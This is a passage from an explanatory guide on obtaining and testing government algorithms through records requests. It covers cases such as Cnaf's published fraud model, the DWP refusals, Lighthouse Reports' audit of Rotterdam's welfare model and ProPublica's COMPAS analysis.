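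If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The court also held that a country may not decide this in advance with a rule that trade secrets normally defeat the right, as an Austrian provision did. The judges did not require the company to publish its algorithm, and a company with a strong claim may still keep many details secret.

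Only the person scored has this right. A journalist cannot use it to ask how Dun & Bradstreet scores other people, and one person's explanation will not show whether a model treats groups differently. A newsroom could ask volunteers to request explanations and share them. Fifty explanations of the same model might show which facts change its results, although volunteers are unlikely to be typical of everyone it scores. The same method could work on BOSCO, since Spain's data protection agency decided in November 2024 that BOSCO's results are automated decisions under the regulation.

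### Code the state owns and code it buys

Suppose a Spanish city buys a model that ranks benefit claimants for fraud checks, and the supplier keeps ownership. The supplier would probably rely more on commercial secrecy than on copyright, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers that a training program produced. Spain's transparency act has a separate exemption for economic and commercial interests. It requires the same weighing of interests as the copyright exemption, so the city could not refuse a request just by citing the supplier's rights.

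The Supreme Court's point about security, that disclosing any program carries some risk, would apply almost unchanged to a supplier's code. Its reasoning on copyright would apply only in part, because the state's copyright argument was weak for lack of a commercial motive, and a supplier has one. A judge might therefore order access on the conditions that the Supreme Court suggested for BOSCO, which could help an expert who wants to test the model more than a reporter who wants to publish it.

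A request for a trained fraud model would also need a different justification. Civio wanted to compare BOSCO's code with the regulations, but no regulation lists the traits of a likely fraudster, so a trained model can't be checked that way. The requester would have to argue that the public needs to know how often the model is wrong and whether it discriminates. Spain's 2022 equality law supports this argument because it directs public bodies to promote ways of reducing bias in the design and training data of their decision-making algorithms. The Supreme Court cited that law in the BOSCO judgment.

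Of the other rulings, the Italian Council of State's applies most directly to a purchased model, because the judges considered the suppliers' secrecy claims and rejected them. It mainly helps people affected by the system. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerned a private company's own scoring. It would apply to the city's model if officials just followed the model's ranking, but only a claimant could use it. The Colombian ruling offers a useful standard of proof, although it concerned an app that belonged to the state. The supplier would cite the iBorderCtrl case, and the requester could answer that the city is using its model on real people.

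If the city owns a custom model under the contract, it would have much the same weak copyright claim as the Spanish government had over BOSCO. A European requester should therefore check the ownership clause before deciding whether to sue for the model.

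## Refusals based on security, privacy and internal deliberation

An office that builds its own model has no supplier to protect, but it can still refuse a request by arguing that release would help people cheat, expose personal data or reveal how officials reached a decision. Two welfare agencies that wrote their own risk models, one British and one French, have refused requests for years, arguing that release would help claimants cheat.

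### The gaming argument in Britain

A fraud model scores a claim partly on what the claimant tells the office. If claimants knew which answers raise the score, the argument goes, dishonest ones would change their answers and the office would pay them. This worry differs from the hacking risk that Spain's ministry raised over BOSCO, because gaming a model requires only its variables and weights.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model since May 2022 to score people who apply for an advance, a loan that tides them over until their first payment of the benefit Universal Credit. Staff review the applications with high scores. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, studied 51 requests about the department's automated fraud detection, made between 2018 and early 2025. The requests came from WhatDoTheyKnow, a site where the charity mySociety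 publishes requests and the replies. The department fully answered 7 requests, partly answered 24 and refused 16, and in 4 cases said it did not hold the information. Most of the full and partial refusals cited section 31 of the UK act, which protects law enforcement. To use that exemption, the department must show that disclosure is likely to cause harm, and the public interest test applies.

Some of what the department withheld could not help anyone cheat. It refused to give the model's error rate and, in earlier replies, to discuss the cost and effectiveness of its AI tools. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the department now withholds details it once disclosed, and has treated even the names of coding languages as too sensitive to release. Jake Hurfurt, who runs the group's investigations, told a mySociety event that the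 department later cited national security at a tribunal hearing, an argument he called "complete nonsense".

The department's refusals were also inconsistent. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the ICO, so people who accepted a refusal went without papers that others received. Three requesters obtained the same data protection impact assessment, which the law requires for risky uses of personal data, and the last copy was much less redacted than the first. In February 2024 the department completed a fairness analysis of the advances model. It refused two requests for such an analysis after that date, then gave a partly redacted copy to someone else in August. It is hard to see why releasing it would have been harmful earlier but not in August. The analysis found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and *The Guardian* reported it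 that December.

### What a claimant can change

Cnaf, the French agency that oversees family and housing benefits for 13.8 million households, also scores claimants for risk. After months of effort, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two retired versions, dating from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018, and published it in *CAF*. The agency withheld the version then in use. According to the trade union CGT Finances, the agency argued that fraudsters who knew the criteria could put together false claims, which would harm public security.

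The agency then changed course and, on 15 January 2026, published the code of a new model, including every variable and its weight. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents this as the first time the agency had put such code online. Readers can use the published variables to test the gaming argument one variable at a time.

The model estimates whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) gives each variable's effect as an odds ratio, the number by which the variable multiplies the odds of such an overpayment when everything else stays the same. The agency built the model from a random sample of 12,000 files, of which 18 percent had such an overpayment, or odds of 18 to 82. An odds ratio of 2.9 would raise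 a household's chance from 18 to 39 percent.

The table shows some of the odds ratios for months in which the agency fills in the claimant's income in advance. The last column is an assessment of what a claimant would have to do to get a lower score.

| Variable | Odds ratio | How to lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more quarterly forms on which the claimant cut the pre-filled income by over €150 a month, with no official check | 2.9 | Make one such correction, or smaller ones |
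| Benefits above €1,400 a month, compared with under €200 | 2.9 | Claim less money |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month, compared with none | 2.6 | Claim less money |
| A child over 19 in the household | 2.1 | Take the child off the file, and lose any benefit that depends on them |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage, compared with none | 0.4 | Declare more income, and receive less |
| A guardianship body manages the file | 0.3 | Have a court appoint one |

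The income corrections are the only items that claimants can easily change without losing anything. A dishonest claimant who knew the rule could keep each false correction just under €150, and an honest one might leave a real mistake uncorrected for fear of an inspection. The agency would have had a fair case for blacking out those two thresholds, but not for withholding the whole list. It also did not use data on claimants' behaviour, such as how often they log in to its website, which would have been easier to manipulate than family size or income.

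Most of the people the model flags are not trying to deceive anyone. Of the checks that the previous model prompted in 2024, 7 percent found fraud. Claimants who have misunderstood the rules cannot plan how to avoid being flagged, and reading the list might help them make fewer mistakes.

The gaming argument is much stronger when fraudsters can invent claimants. Employers and other agencies have records of a real household's income and children, but a gang that makes up an applicant can choose every answer. This problem affects the British advances model because it scores people at the start of a claim, when the department knows little about them. In 2019 the department found people sharing advice on social media about how to obtain advances by fraud. The department therefore has a better reason to withhold the model's weights than the French agency had, but that reason does not justify withholding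 an error rate or a fairness analysis.

Requesters can also point to random checks, which limit what anyone gains by gaming a model. The British department sends some low-scoring applications to caseworkers without telling them which ones they are. The French agency checks 6,000 randomly chosen files a year. It also plans to track the share of checked files that contain an overpayment. If that share fell sharply after publication, gaming could be the cause, though pre-filled forms should also reduce errors.

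### The French lawsuit

The dispute over the old code continued after the new code was published. In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations had asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the agency's refusal to stop scoring claimants. They argue that the scoring discriminates and breaks data protection law. More groups joined the case in January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) calls on the court to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice.

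Five days after it published the new code, the agency filed a brief that still defended secrecy for the code in dispute and did not mention the publication, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). On 28 January the group requested the version that the agency had used until that month, and it had received no answer when it replied to the brief. The agency had previously released retired versions and withheld the current one, which was consistent with its argument about gaming. It has now published the current model but kept the retired one secret, even though nobody can game a model that is no longer in use.

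The claimants got some of their best evidence through the agency's ethics committee rather than a records request. The agency had given the committee, which includes some of the claimant groups, an internal study of the old and new models. The study compares the households with the top 5 percent of scores with all recipients, and the claimants say it shows that both models over-select some legally protected groups. The agency disputes that the study is reliable evidence and argues that a model designed to find overpayments will inevitably select poorer households more often than richer ones.

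The committee's minutes for November 2025 record that inspectors check nearly every file in the top 1 percent of scores. The claimants cite this to argue that the score in effect determines who is inspected, while the agency says that its inspectors decide. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Personal data in training files

Agencies have a stronger case for withholding training data on privacy grounds than for withholding a list of variables on the grounds that people could game the system. Gabriel Geiger, who leads Lighthouse Reports' work on algorithms, advised the audience at the mySociety event to make requests in three stages, because an agency that is asked for everything at once may refuse it all. The first stage covers impact assessments, contracts and the guide to the database. The second covers manuals, variables, weights and performance tests,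 and the third covers training data, code and the model file. Reporters obtained Rotterdam's training data only because the city released them by accident.

An office can black out the prices in a contract and leave a useful document. Training data are harder to redact. Removing names is often not enough, because the details that make a row useful for testing a model, such as income, illness and family, can also identify the person.

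Suppose a city trains a model on the files of all 12,000 households that receive its benefits, then releases the files without names, addresses or dates of birth. Suppose too that the city's households resemble the French sample, in which a guardianship body manages 3 percent of files, 6 percent include a child over 19, and 5 percent show maintenance payments from a former partner. If these traits are unrelated, the numbers shrink quickly:

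- 12,000 × 0.03 = 360 households with a guardian;
- 360 × 0.06 = about 22 that also have a child over 19;
- 22 × 0.05 = about 1 that also receives maintenance.

A neighbour who knows these three facts can find the row and read everything else in it, including the family's income and whether an investigator found an overpayment. In practice the traits are related, so the number of matching rows might be five or zero. But the file has 17 variables, so the neighbour could try many others.

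The French sample would be safer to release because it contains only about one in 1,150 recipient households. On the same assumptions, roughly 1,240 households in France would share the three traits, and the neighbour could not tell whether the row belonged to the family next door. A requester refused on privacy grounds should therefore ask for a random sample, with incomes and ages in broad bands, before giving up on individual rows.

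Summary tables are the easiest substitute to obtain. The French agency published one with its model. It shows, for example, that 32 percent of the sampled files with a child over 19 contained a large overpayment, compared with 17 percent of the others. Such tables show how the labels differ between groups, but usually for one trait at a time, so they would not show whether the model treats young single mothers worse than either young people or single mothers in general.

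Tables can also leak personal data when someone combines them. If one table reports that 9 of the 22 households in the city example had an overpayment, and another reports 8 of the 21 that receive no maintenance, subtraction shows that the one household receiving maintenance had an overpayment. The ICO uses the term "mosaic effect" for the harm that can come from combining harmless disclosures. Offices usually prevent it by hiding small counts, which is reasonable if they hide only those.

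Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to imitate patterns in real ones. A researcher can use them to check that code runs, or to see how a model scores many plausible people. They are poor evidence about what happened to real claimants, because the program may leave out the rare cases in which a model fails. If it imitates those cases too closely, it may reproduce a real person's record. A requester who accepts synthetic data should ask how the office made them and how it compared them with the originals.

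With supervised access, researchers work on the real data under the office's control and take away only results that staff have checked. Of the substitutes for release, this is the best for testing a model, because the rows stay complete. It is also the furthest from a public record, because the office chooses who may look and on what terms. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores families for the risk of child abuse, has made the underlying data available to researchers. At the mySociety event, Morgan Currie described this as a gold standard for transparency and said it had led to a good deal of research, some of it very critical.

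Offices rarely have to create new tables or synthetic data, so requesters usually have to negotiate for these substitutes. But privacy is no reason to withhold the description of a dataset, because a list of column headings identifies nobody. The British welfare department released its data glossary without redactions.

### Officials' prompts and chatbot logs

When officials use a chatbot, they create a written record of their questions and its answers. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published an early release of such logs, the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. The magazine had first asked for his whole history, and his department refused because it mixed personal and official use. A second request, limited to official use, succeeded. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts to appear on, and what terms such as "quantum"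 meant.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development was much more restrictive. Department of Government Efficiency staff there used AI to look for regulations to repeal. When Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, asked for records of the work, the housing department withheld more than 100 documents, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED. For nearly all of them it cited Exemption 5 of the federal act, which includes the deliberative process privilege. This privilege protects discussion before a decision so that officials can speak frankly to each other. For a handful, the stated reason was "draft of AI prompt" or "deliberative AI input".

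"There is no AI exemption under FOIA," John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED. He argued that the privilege exists to protect the candour of people and does not cover computers. Mark Fagan, who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, was more sympathetic to the department. He said that officials often need several prompts to work through a problem, so much of the exchange is deliberative, and that nobody expects them to disclose their Google searches.

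Each of them is right about part of a chat log. A prompt in which an official describes a half-formed plan can reveal that person's thinking as clearly as an email to a colleague. The 1993 ruling that let the Centers for Disease Control withhold a researcher's programs as internal deliberation supports withholding such a prompt. The chatbot's answer contains no official's opinion, although it may reveal the question. The 2016 rule on foreseeable harm requires the agency to explain how release could make staff less frank, which would be hard if the official had copied the answer into a published analysis.

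Standing prompts are the best target for a request. A prompt that staff run on every regulation works like an instruction manual, and the deliberative process privilege does not cover rules that an agency has adopted and applies. One file that the housing department withheld has "Workflow Prompt Directory" in its name. The department said the file involved deliberation about changes to regulations, which is a weak reason if staff used the directory routinely. It also cited the presidential communications privilege, which generally covers only the president and close advisers.

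On 31 July 2026, The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military, asked the US Defense Department for chatbot records showing how senior officials use generative AI. It sued on 15 September, about when the 30 working days that the Freedom of Information Act allows in unusual circumstances ran out. Democracy Defenders Fund filed the suit for the newsroom. According to its announcement, *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026), the complaint seeks records created by the defense secretary, his deputy and other senior officials. The newsroom wants to know whether any of them have entered classified material into commercial chatbots.

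The suit challenges the department's failure to produce the records in time, so the department may still claim exemptions. It could properly withhold any prompt that contains classified information, and those prompts are the evidence the newsroom most wants. The newsroom could instead make a narrower request for the names of the chatbots each official used, the dates of use, and any report of a security breach involving those chatbots. The department could black out the secret parts of such a report but would still have to release the rest.

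## Testing a system with its model and training data: Rotterdam

Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the code, the model file and the training data, without the labels, for Rotterdam's welfare fraud model. They used these files to test whether the model flagged some groups of people more often than others.

### How the reporters got the files

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the city answered the first request with the source code that trained the model, a list of the input variables and their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance, and the handbook for its data scientists. In December 2021 Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch broadcaster VPRO published a partial audit based on this material. The reporters could not yet calculate anyone's score, because the city had not sent the model file.

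Getting the model file took about another year. The city argued that releasing it would let people game the system, and the reporters replied that claimants could hardly change most of the characteristics in the model, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the Lighthouse team's account of its tactics.

While the reporters appealed, they also negotiated with city officials. At one point the city agreed to create synthetic data so they could train a similar model, though that model would have been weak evidence about the one the city used. At another point it agreed to let them test the real training data in its "basement", on a computer with no network connection, and take away only totals. Each time, the city backed out at the last moment. When officials stopped replying, the reporters sent new requests and slowly received more documents.

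An independent committee heard the appeal in September 2022. The case was so unfamiliar that the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model file as a PDF. Days later, officials invited the reporters to city hall and agreed to hand over the file. The reporters are convinced they would never have got it without the informal talks, though the hearing and the prospect of a court case probably helped too. The reporters published their results in March 2023, which Feathers pointed out was six years after the city began using the model.

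### Training data in a web page

The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent an HTML file with a bar chart (histogram) for each variable, showing, for example, how many people had lived at their address for a given number of days. When the reporters inspected the file's code, they found the individual records behind the charts, which were not needed to draw them. The city later confirmed the mistake, said that "this should not have happened", and reported it to its privacy officer.

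The records covered 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated. They contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they included details of people's health, relationships and finances, which could still have identified some of them.

The reporters moved the data to a secure location and restricted access. After consulting privacy experts and media freedom lawyers, they decided to keep the data for their analysis and delete it after publication. They relied on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law and on the public interest in a system that had selected thousands of people for investigation. The city asked them to delete the data.

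The people in the file had not agreed to any of this, and the city's mistake did not reduce their right to privacy. But the reporters needed the records only to test the model, and they published synthetic records in place of the real ones. For one chart they did use the scores of 1,000 real people, after changing each score slightly so that nobody could recognise a person by an exact score. Anyone who receives charts or spreadsheets from a public body should check them for hidden records before posting them online.

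### How the model scored people

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model, which the city began using in 2017. The city took over development in 2018 and retrained the model every year. The reporters received the version the city used in 2020 and 2021.

That version had 315 input variables, including age, sex, district, the length of the person's last relationship and the number of times the person had emailed the city. According to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the variables recorded caseworkers' subjective assessments. Some of these lost their meaning when the city converted them to numbers. In the comment field, any comment became a 1 and a blank became a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that the model used their notes.

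The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer leads to a number. Each of Rotterdam's trees had up to nine questions. During training, the program builds the trees one after another, building each new tree to correct the errors that remain. To score someone, Rotterdam's model added up the numbers from its 500 trees and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

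If one person's numbers add up to −0.2, a common conversion, the formula in the earlier invented two-input fraud model, gives a score of 0.45. If only the person's sex is changed, they may follow a different branch in any tree that uses sex and end at a different number. If the new total is 0.2, the score rises to 0.55.

Unlike the two-input model, a model made of decision trees has no single weight for being a woman. A tree might use children and relationships to score women, and Dutch language skills and finances to score men. The same trait can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

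The model learned from past investigations of people labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label also covered people who had broken the rules by mistake. Rotterdam ranked all recipients by score and treated the top tenth, about 3,000 people, as high risk. It investigated roughly 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, and might not investigate the same person two years in a row. Some investigations involved only document checks, while others included home visits in which investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

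### Two tests of equal treatment

The reporters wanted to know whether the model flagged some groups more often than others. They used two of the many mathematical definitions of fairness. The simpler one, statistical parity, holds when people in two groups have the same probability of being flagged:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means that the model flags a person as high risk, and G is the person's group, for example 1 for women and 0 for men. The reporters set the threshold so that 10 percent of people in the training data scored above it, because the city's code defined high risk that way. A group is overrepresented if more than 10 percent of its members score above the threshold. If 17 percent do, the group is overrepresented by a factor of 1.7. Other thresholds gave similar results.

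Statistical parity can fail even if the model ignores the trait in question. If the women in the data were younger than the men, they would get higher scores because of their age. Controlled statistical parity therefore compares people who are alike in every other respect:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

C stands for the other characteristics, and c for one particular combination of them. Real data rarely contain a man and a woman who match on more than 300 variables, so the reporters created the matches themselves:

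1. They made two copies of the training data.
2. They set everyone's sex to male in one copy and to female in the other, and left the other variables unchanged.
3. They ran the model on both copies, so that each person got two scores.
4. They compared the share of people above the threshold in each copy.

Since the copies differ in only one trait, that trait must cause any difference in their scores. This changed-copy test requires a working model, but nobody has to understand all 500 trees.

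Some variables have to change together. For example, a person with two children must also count as a parent. The reporters found more than 130 such rules by reading the source code and the data, and followed them when they changed the copies. For variables with thousands of possible values, such as days at an address, they tested a few exact values (0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000) rather than ranges, because a tree might split people in the middle of a range.

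A model can behave differently on people in its training data than on new people. To check for this, the reporters also ran every test on synthetic data that they generated from the real records. The results were mostly similar.

### What the tests found

This table shows the main differences. "Real records" means the reporters compared the people in the data as they were, and "changed copies" means they altered only the listed traits.

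| Comparison | Test | How often the model flagged the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Changed copies | 1.25 times as often |
| People with poor Dutch and people with strong Dutch | Changed copies | Nearly 2.22 times as often |
| Parents and people without children | Real records | Slightly more than twice as often |
| People with and without financial problems | Real records | More than twice as often |
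| Mothers with financial problems and men with the opposite traits | Changed copies | Almost three times as often |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | Changed copies | More than five times as often |

The figure for women is the ratio of two factors. In the all-female copy of the data, 11.3 percent of people scored above the high-risk threshold, so women were overrepresented by a factor of 1.13. In the all-male copy, 9.0 percent did, so men were underrepresented by a factor of 0.90. Dividing 11.3 by 9.0 gives 1.26. Lighthouse Reports gives 1.25, probably because it used unrounded numbers. The model would flag about 1,436 of the 12,707 people in the data if all of them were women and about 1,144 if all were men, so the difference in sex alone adds about 290 people to the high-risk group.

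In the real records, women's scores averaged only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing sex alone produced a difference of almost 0.02. Other differences between men and women must have offset some of the penalty for being a woman. The reporters suggest that women may have had better Dutch. In the synthetic data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, although being a woman still raised a person's score. Someone who saw only the average scores of men and women could have underestimated the model's use of sex or missed it.

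The opposite happened for parents. They were overrepresented by a factor of almost 1.7 in the real records, but changing everyone's record to show one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other things parents had in common, such as having been in a relationship.

The finding on Dutch is the strongest evidence of ethnic discrimination, but it is indirect, because the model used about 20 variables on language and none on ethnicity or place of birth. Nationally, 51 percent of people on municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background, and 9 percent a Western one. The city refused to give the figures for Rotterdam. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that advises the government, has said that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Still, the model did not give every migrant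 group higher scores. Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were underrepresented in the high-risk group. About half the people in the data had the language code 0, and the city did not know what the code meant.

Age affected the score more than any other variable. Changing age alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27. People under 27 make up about 6.93 percent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative sample of 12,707 would include about 880 of them. In a group of 52, chance alone could easily make a true fraud rate of 50 percent look like 40 or 60 percent.

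To study combinations of traits, the reporters invented profiles based partly on more than a dozen interviews with people the city had investigated. They also asked welfare recipients to use data protection law to request their own scores. In one copy of the data, the reporters gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, and in another those of a single Dutch man. More than 26 percent of the first copy scored above the threshold. The difference was fivefold, so the figure for the second copy was probably about 5 percent or less. Because the reporters chose traits they already knew raised the score, this difference shows how far apart the model could score two people, not how it treated a typical migrant.

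WIRED also showed how the traits would change one person's place in the city's ranking, where place 30,000 is the riskiest. A typical 30-year-old man was at 16,815. Changing his gender to female moved him up 4,542 places, adding two children 2,134, making him single after a long relationship 3,267, and adding trouble paying bills 1,959. Together, these changes put him at 28,717, beyond the cut-off of 27,000. The places are estimates, because the reporters did not have the scores of all 30,000 recipients and simulated them from the average and spread that the city provided. The number of places for each trait also depends on the order in which the reporters added the traits.

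### What the tests could not show

The hidden records did not include the labels, so the reporters did not know which people the city had found breaking the rules. They asked whether investigators had found more fraud in some groups than in others, but the city declined to say, citing unspecified legal grounds. Without that information, the reporters could not calculate error rates for men and women, or for people with good and poor Dutch. If the real training data in the city's basement included the labels, the abandoned plan to run tests there might have let them calculate these rates.

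A model designed to find fraud would flag a group more often if its members broke the rules more often, and statistical parity does not account for this. The changed-copy test shows that the model used a person's sex, but not whether doing so made its predictions better or worse.

Labels would not have fully settled the question either, because they also reflect whom the city chose to investigate. The training data included people the city had picked at random, people it had investigated because of anonymous tips, and people in a category it had investigated as a whole, such as all men in one postcode. The labels of the randomly selected people would have been the fairest evidence, but the city would not say how it had selected each person.

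The selection also made the data unrepresentative. About half the people in the data had broken the rules, compared with around 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. Scores were therefore higher in the training data than in the whole welfare population, and the threshold was higher than the real one. With a threshold that approximated the real one, the model would flag nearly 50 percent of the migrant mother copy instead of 26 percent. The model probably favoured the same groups in the real population, but the gaps between groups could be quite different in size.

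Some of the altered people would also be unusual in real life, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and a model's scores for unusual people are weak evidence of how it works in ordinary use. Finally, the reporters tested only one version. About 70 percent of the variables were the same in the 2017–2018 version, but the city had retrained the model on new data since then, so the results may not apply to people it flagged in earlier years.

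The city did share its own tests of overall accuracy, which found the model 50 percent better at predicting fraud than random selection. If random checks find a violation in 21 of every 100 cases, the model would find one in about 32, so about two thirds of the people it selected would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed another of the city's accuracy measures for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the 50 percent figure is right, but the improvement is small for a system that used so much personal information.

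### The city's response

The reporters sent the city their methods and results and gave it three weeks to reply, much longer than journalists usually allow. The city called the results "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable". It acknowledged the bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It had also concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migration background, although some Dutch-born residents also have trouble reading and writing.

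Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned the city about this in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie*. The report found that the model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a proxy, and that people could not properly see what part the algorithm played in their selection.

A 2021 letter from the city alderman responsible for welfare listed the variables the city had removed. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the list. The city removed sex and several language variables, but kept age, the number of children, the length of the current relationship and a mother's age when she had her first child. The last of these could have helped a model identify mothers even without a variable for sex.

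Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a September letter answering a councillor's questions, argues that the model had never selected people for fraud investigations. It had selected them for re-examinations, periodic interviews in which an official checks whether a person's benefit is still correct. The official followed the same procedure whether the model or a random draw had selected the person. Fraud investigations began only with a specific tip or report and involved no algorithm.

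The distinction matters because an interview that corrects a mistake early can save someone from a large debt. But it does not change the finding that the model selected some groups more often than others. The reporters also found that small errors had led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and the loss of benefits. In one case, an official review upheld a mother's complaint about investigators who had searched her laundry and questioned her in front of her children.

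The letter also claims that the city had been completely transparent with Lighthouse Reports. But the city had resisted releasing the model file, never released the labels, and declined to share details of the replacement model it was developing.

The city's letter says that it had paused work on that replacement, although a newspaper had reported in July 2023 that the city had scrapped it. Van Schie and colleagues write that Rotterdam discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after the investigation, but the city had last used it in 2021. The investigation could have influenced the decision to stop developing a replacement, though the letter does not say so. In the same month, according to the *Public Affairs Monitor*, a bulletin from the Dutch employee insurance agency UWV, the national data protection authority ordered the city to establish what harm its discriminatory algorithms had caused.

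### What each file made possible

The reporters learned only from the source code that the city had written a bias test that it never ran. The test checked whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented in the high-risk group. The city said it had run similar tests instead. The code also helped the reporters find the rules that linked variables. Without those rules, they would have tested more made-up people whose characteristics could not occur together.

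Without the model file, they would have had no scores, and so none of the figures in the table above. They would have learned from the importance list in the city's first reply that age mattered most, but not whether being young raised or lowered the score. They also could not have rebuilt the model from the code and the training data, because the data lacked the labels that a training program learns to predict.

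The training data were the least essential of the three. The reporters could have run the changed-copy test on invented people, and they might have seen from the city's histogram of ages how few young people the data contained, if its bars were narrow enough. But each histogram described only one variable, so without the individual records they could not have seen that other differences between men and women hid part of the penalty for women, or that most of the difference between parents and other people came from traits other than parenthood.

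Lighthouse Reports published its scripts and data on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with a web application that reconstructs the scoring. The synthetic records have let others continue the work without access to real people's files. *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (Versluis, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used them to train new models and compared the results for 13 of the reporters' profiles. Giving some records more or less weight in training reduced the differences between groups, but small changes to the data could alter those differences substantially. The thesis could not determine whether the fairer models were also better at finding violations, because it had no real labels either.

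## Testing a system from released scores and outcomes

The Rotterdam reporters could run the city's model but did not know which of the people it scored had broken the rules. Other investigators have had people's scores and records of what happened to those people afterwards, but not the model. These records allow anyone to count the model's mistakes and compare them between groups, but they do not show how the model works.

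### The Florida records

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 2016 the US newsroom ProPublica tested it with records from Broward County, Florida, where judges used the scores in deciding whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters chose the county partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. In response to their public records request, the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept only the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial.

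To find out what these people did next, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Typing errors in the records led to some wrong matches, which made up 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases the reporters checked. They also collected jail and prison records so they could leave out the time people spent locked up.

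In its test of COMPAS risk scores, ProPublica counted someone as reoffending if police booked the person into jail for a new offence within two years of the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. The two-year period came from the user guide from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS. Because this definition measures arrests rather than crimes, someone who committed a burglary but was never caught counts as not reoffending.

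COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk. The reporters treated every score above 4 as higher risk. Their main test covered 7,214 people, including these Black and white defendants:

| Group and outcome | Scored 1–4 | Scored 5–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
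| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but had been scored as higher risk, was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had been scored as low risk, was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. ProPublica concluded from these differences that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Some critics thought the cutoff for higher risk was too low. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16 and 5 percent, but the ratio between them grew.

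### The developer's reply

Northpointe answered that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone who receives it. The score's predictive value, the share of higher-scoring defendants who reoffended, was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. The gap is small and does not suggest that COMPAS exaggerated the risk of Black defendants.

Both sides calculated correctly from the same table. A judge who sees a high score cares about the predictive value, which is the likelihood that a defendant with that score will reoffend. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who is not going to reoffend, because it is the chance of getting a high score anyway.

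### Why both kinds of fairness cannot hold

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two measures are mathematically related. In a group of N people, p is the base rate, the share who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

- The score correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people.
- It wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR people.

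Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, the number of wrong flags divided by the number of correct ones equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. That gives:

(1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

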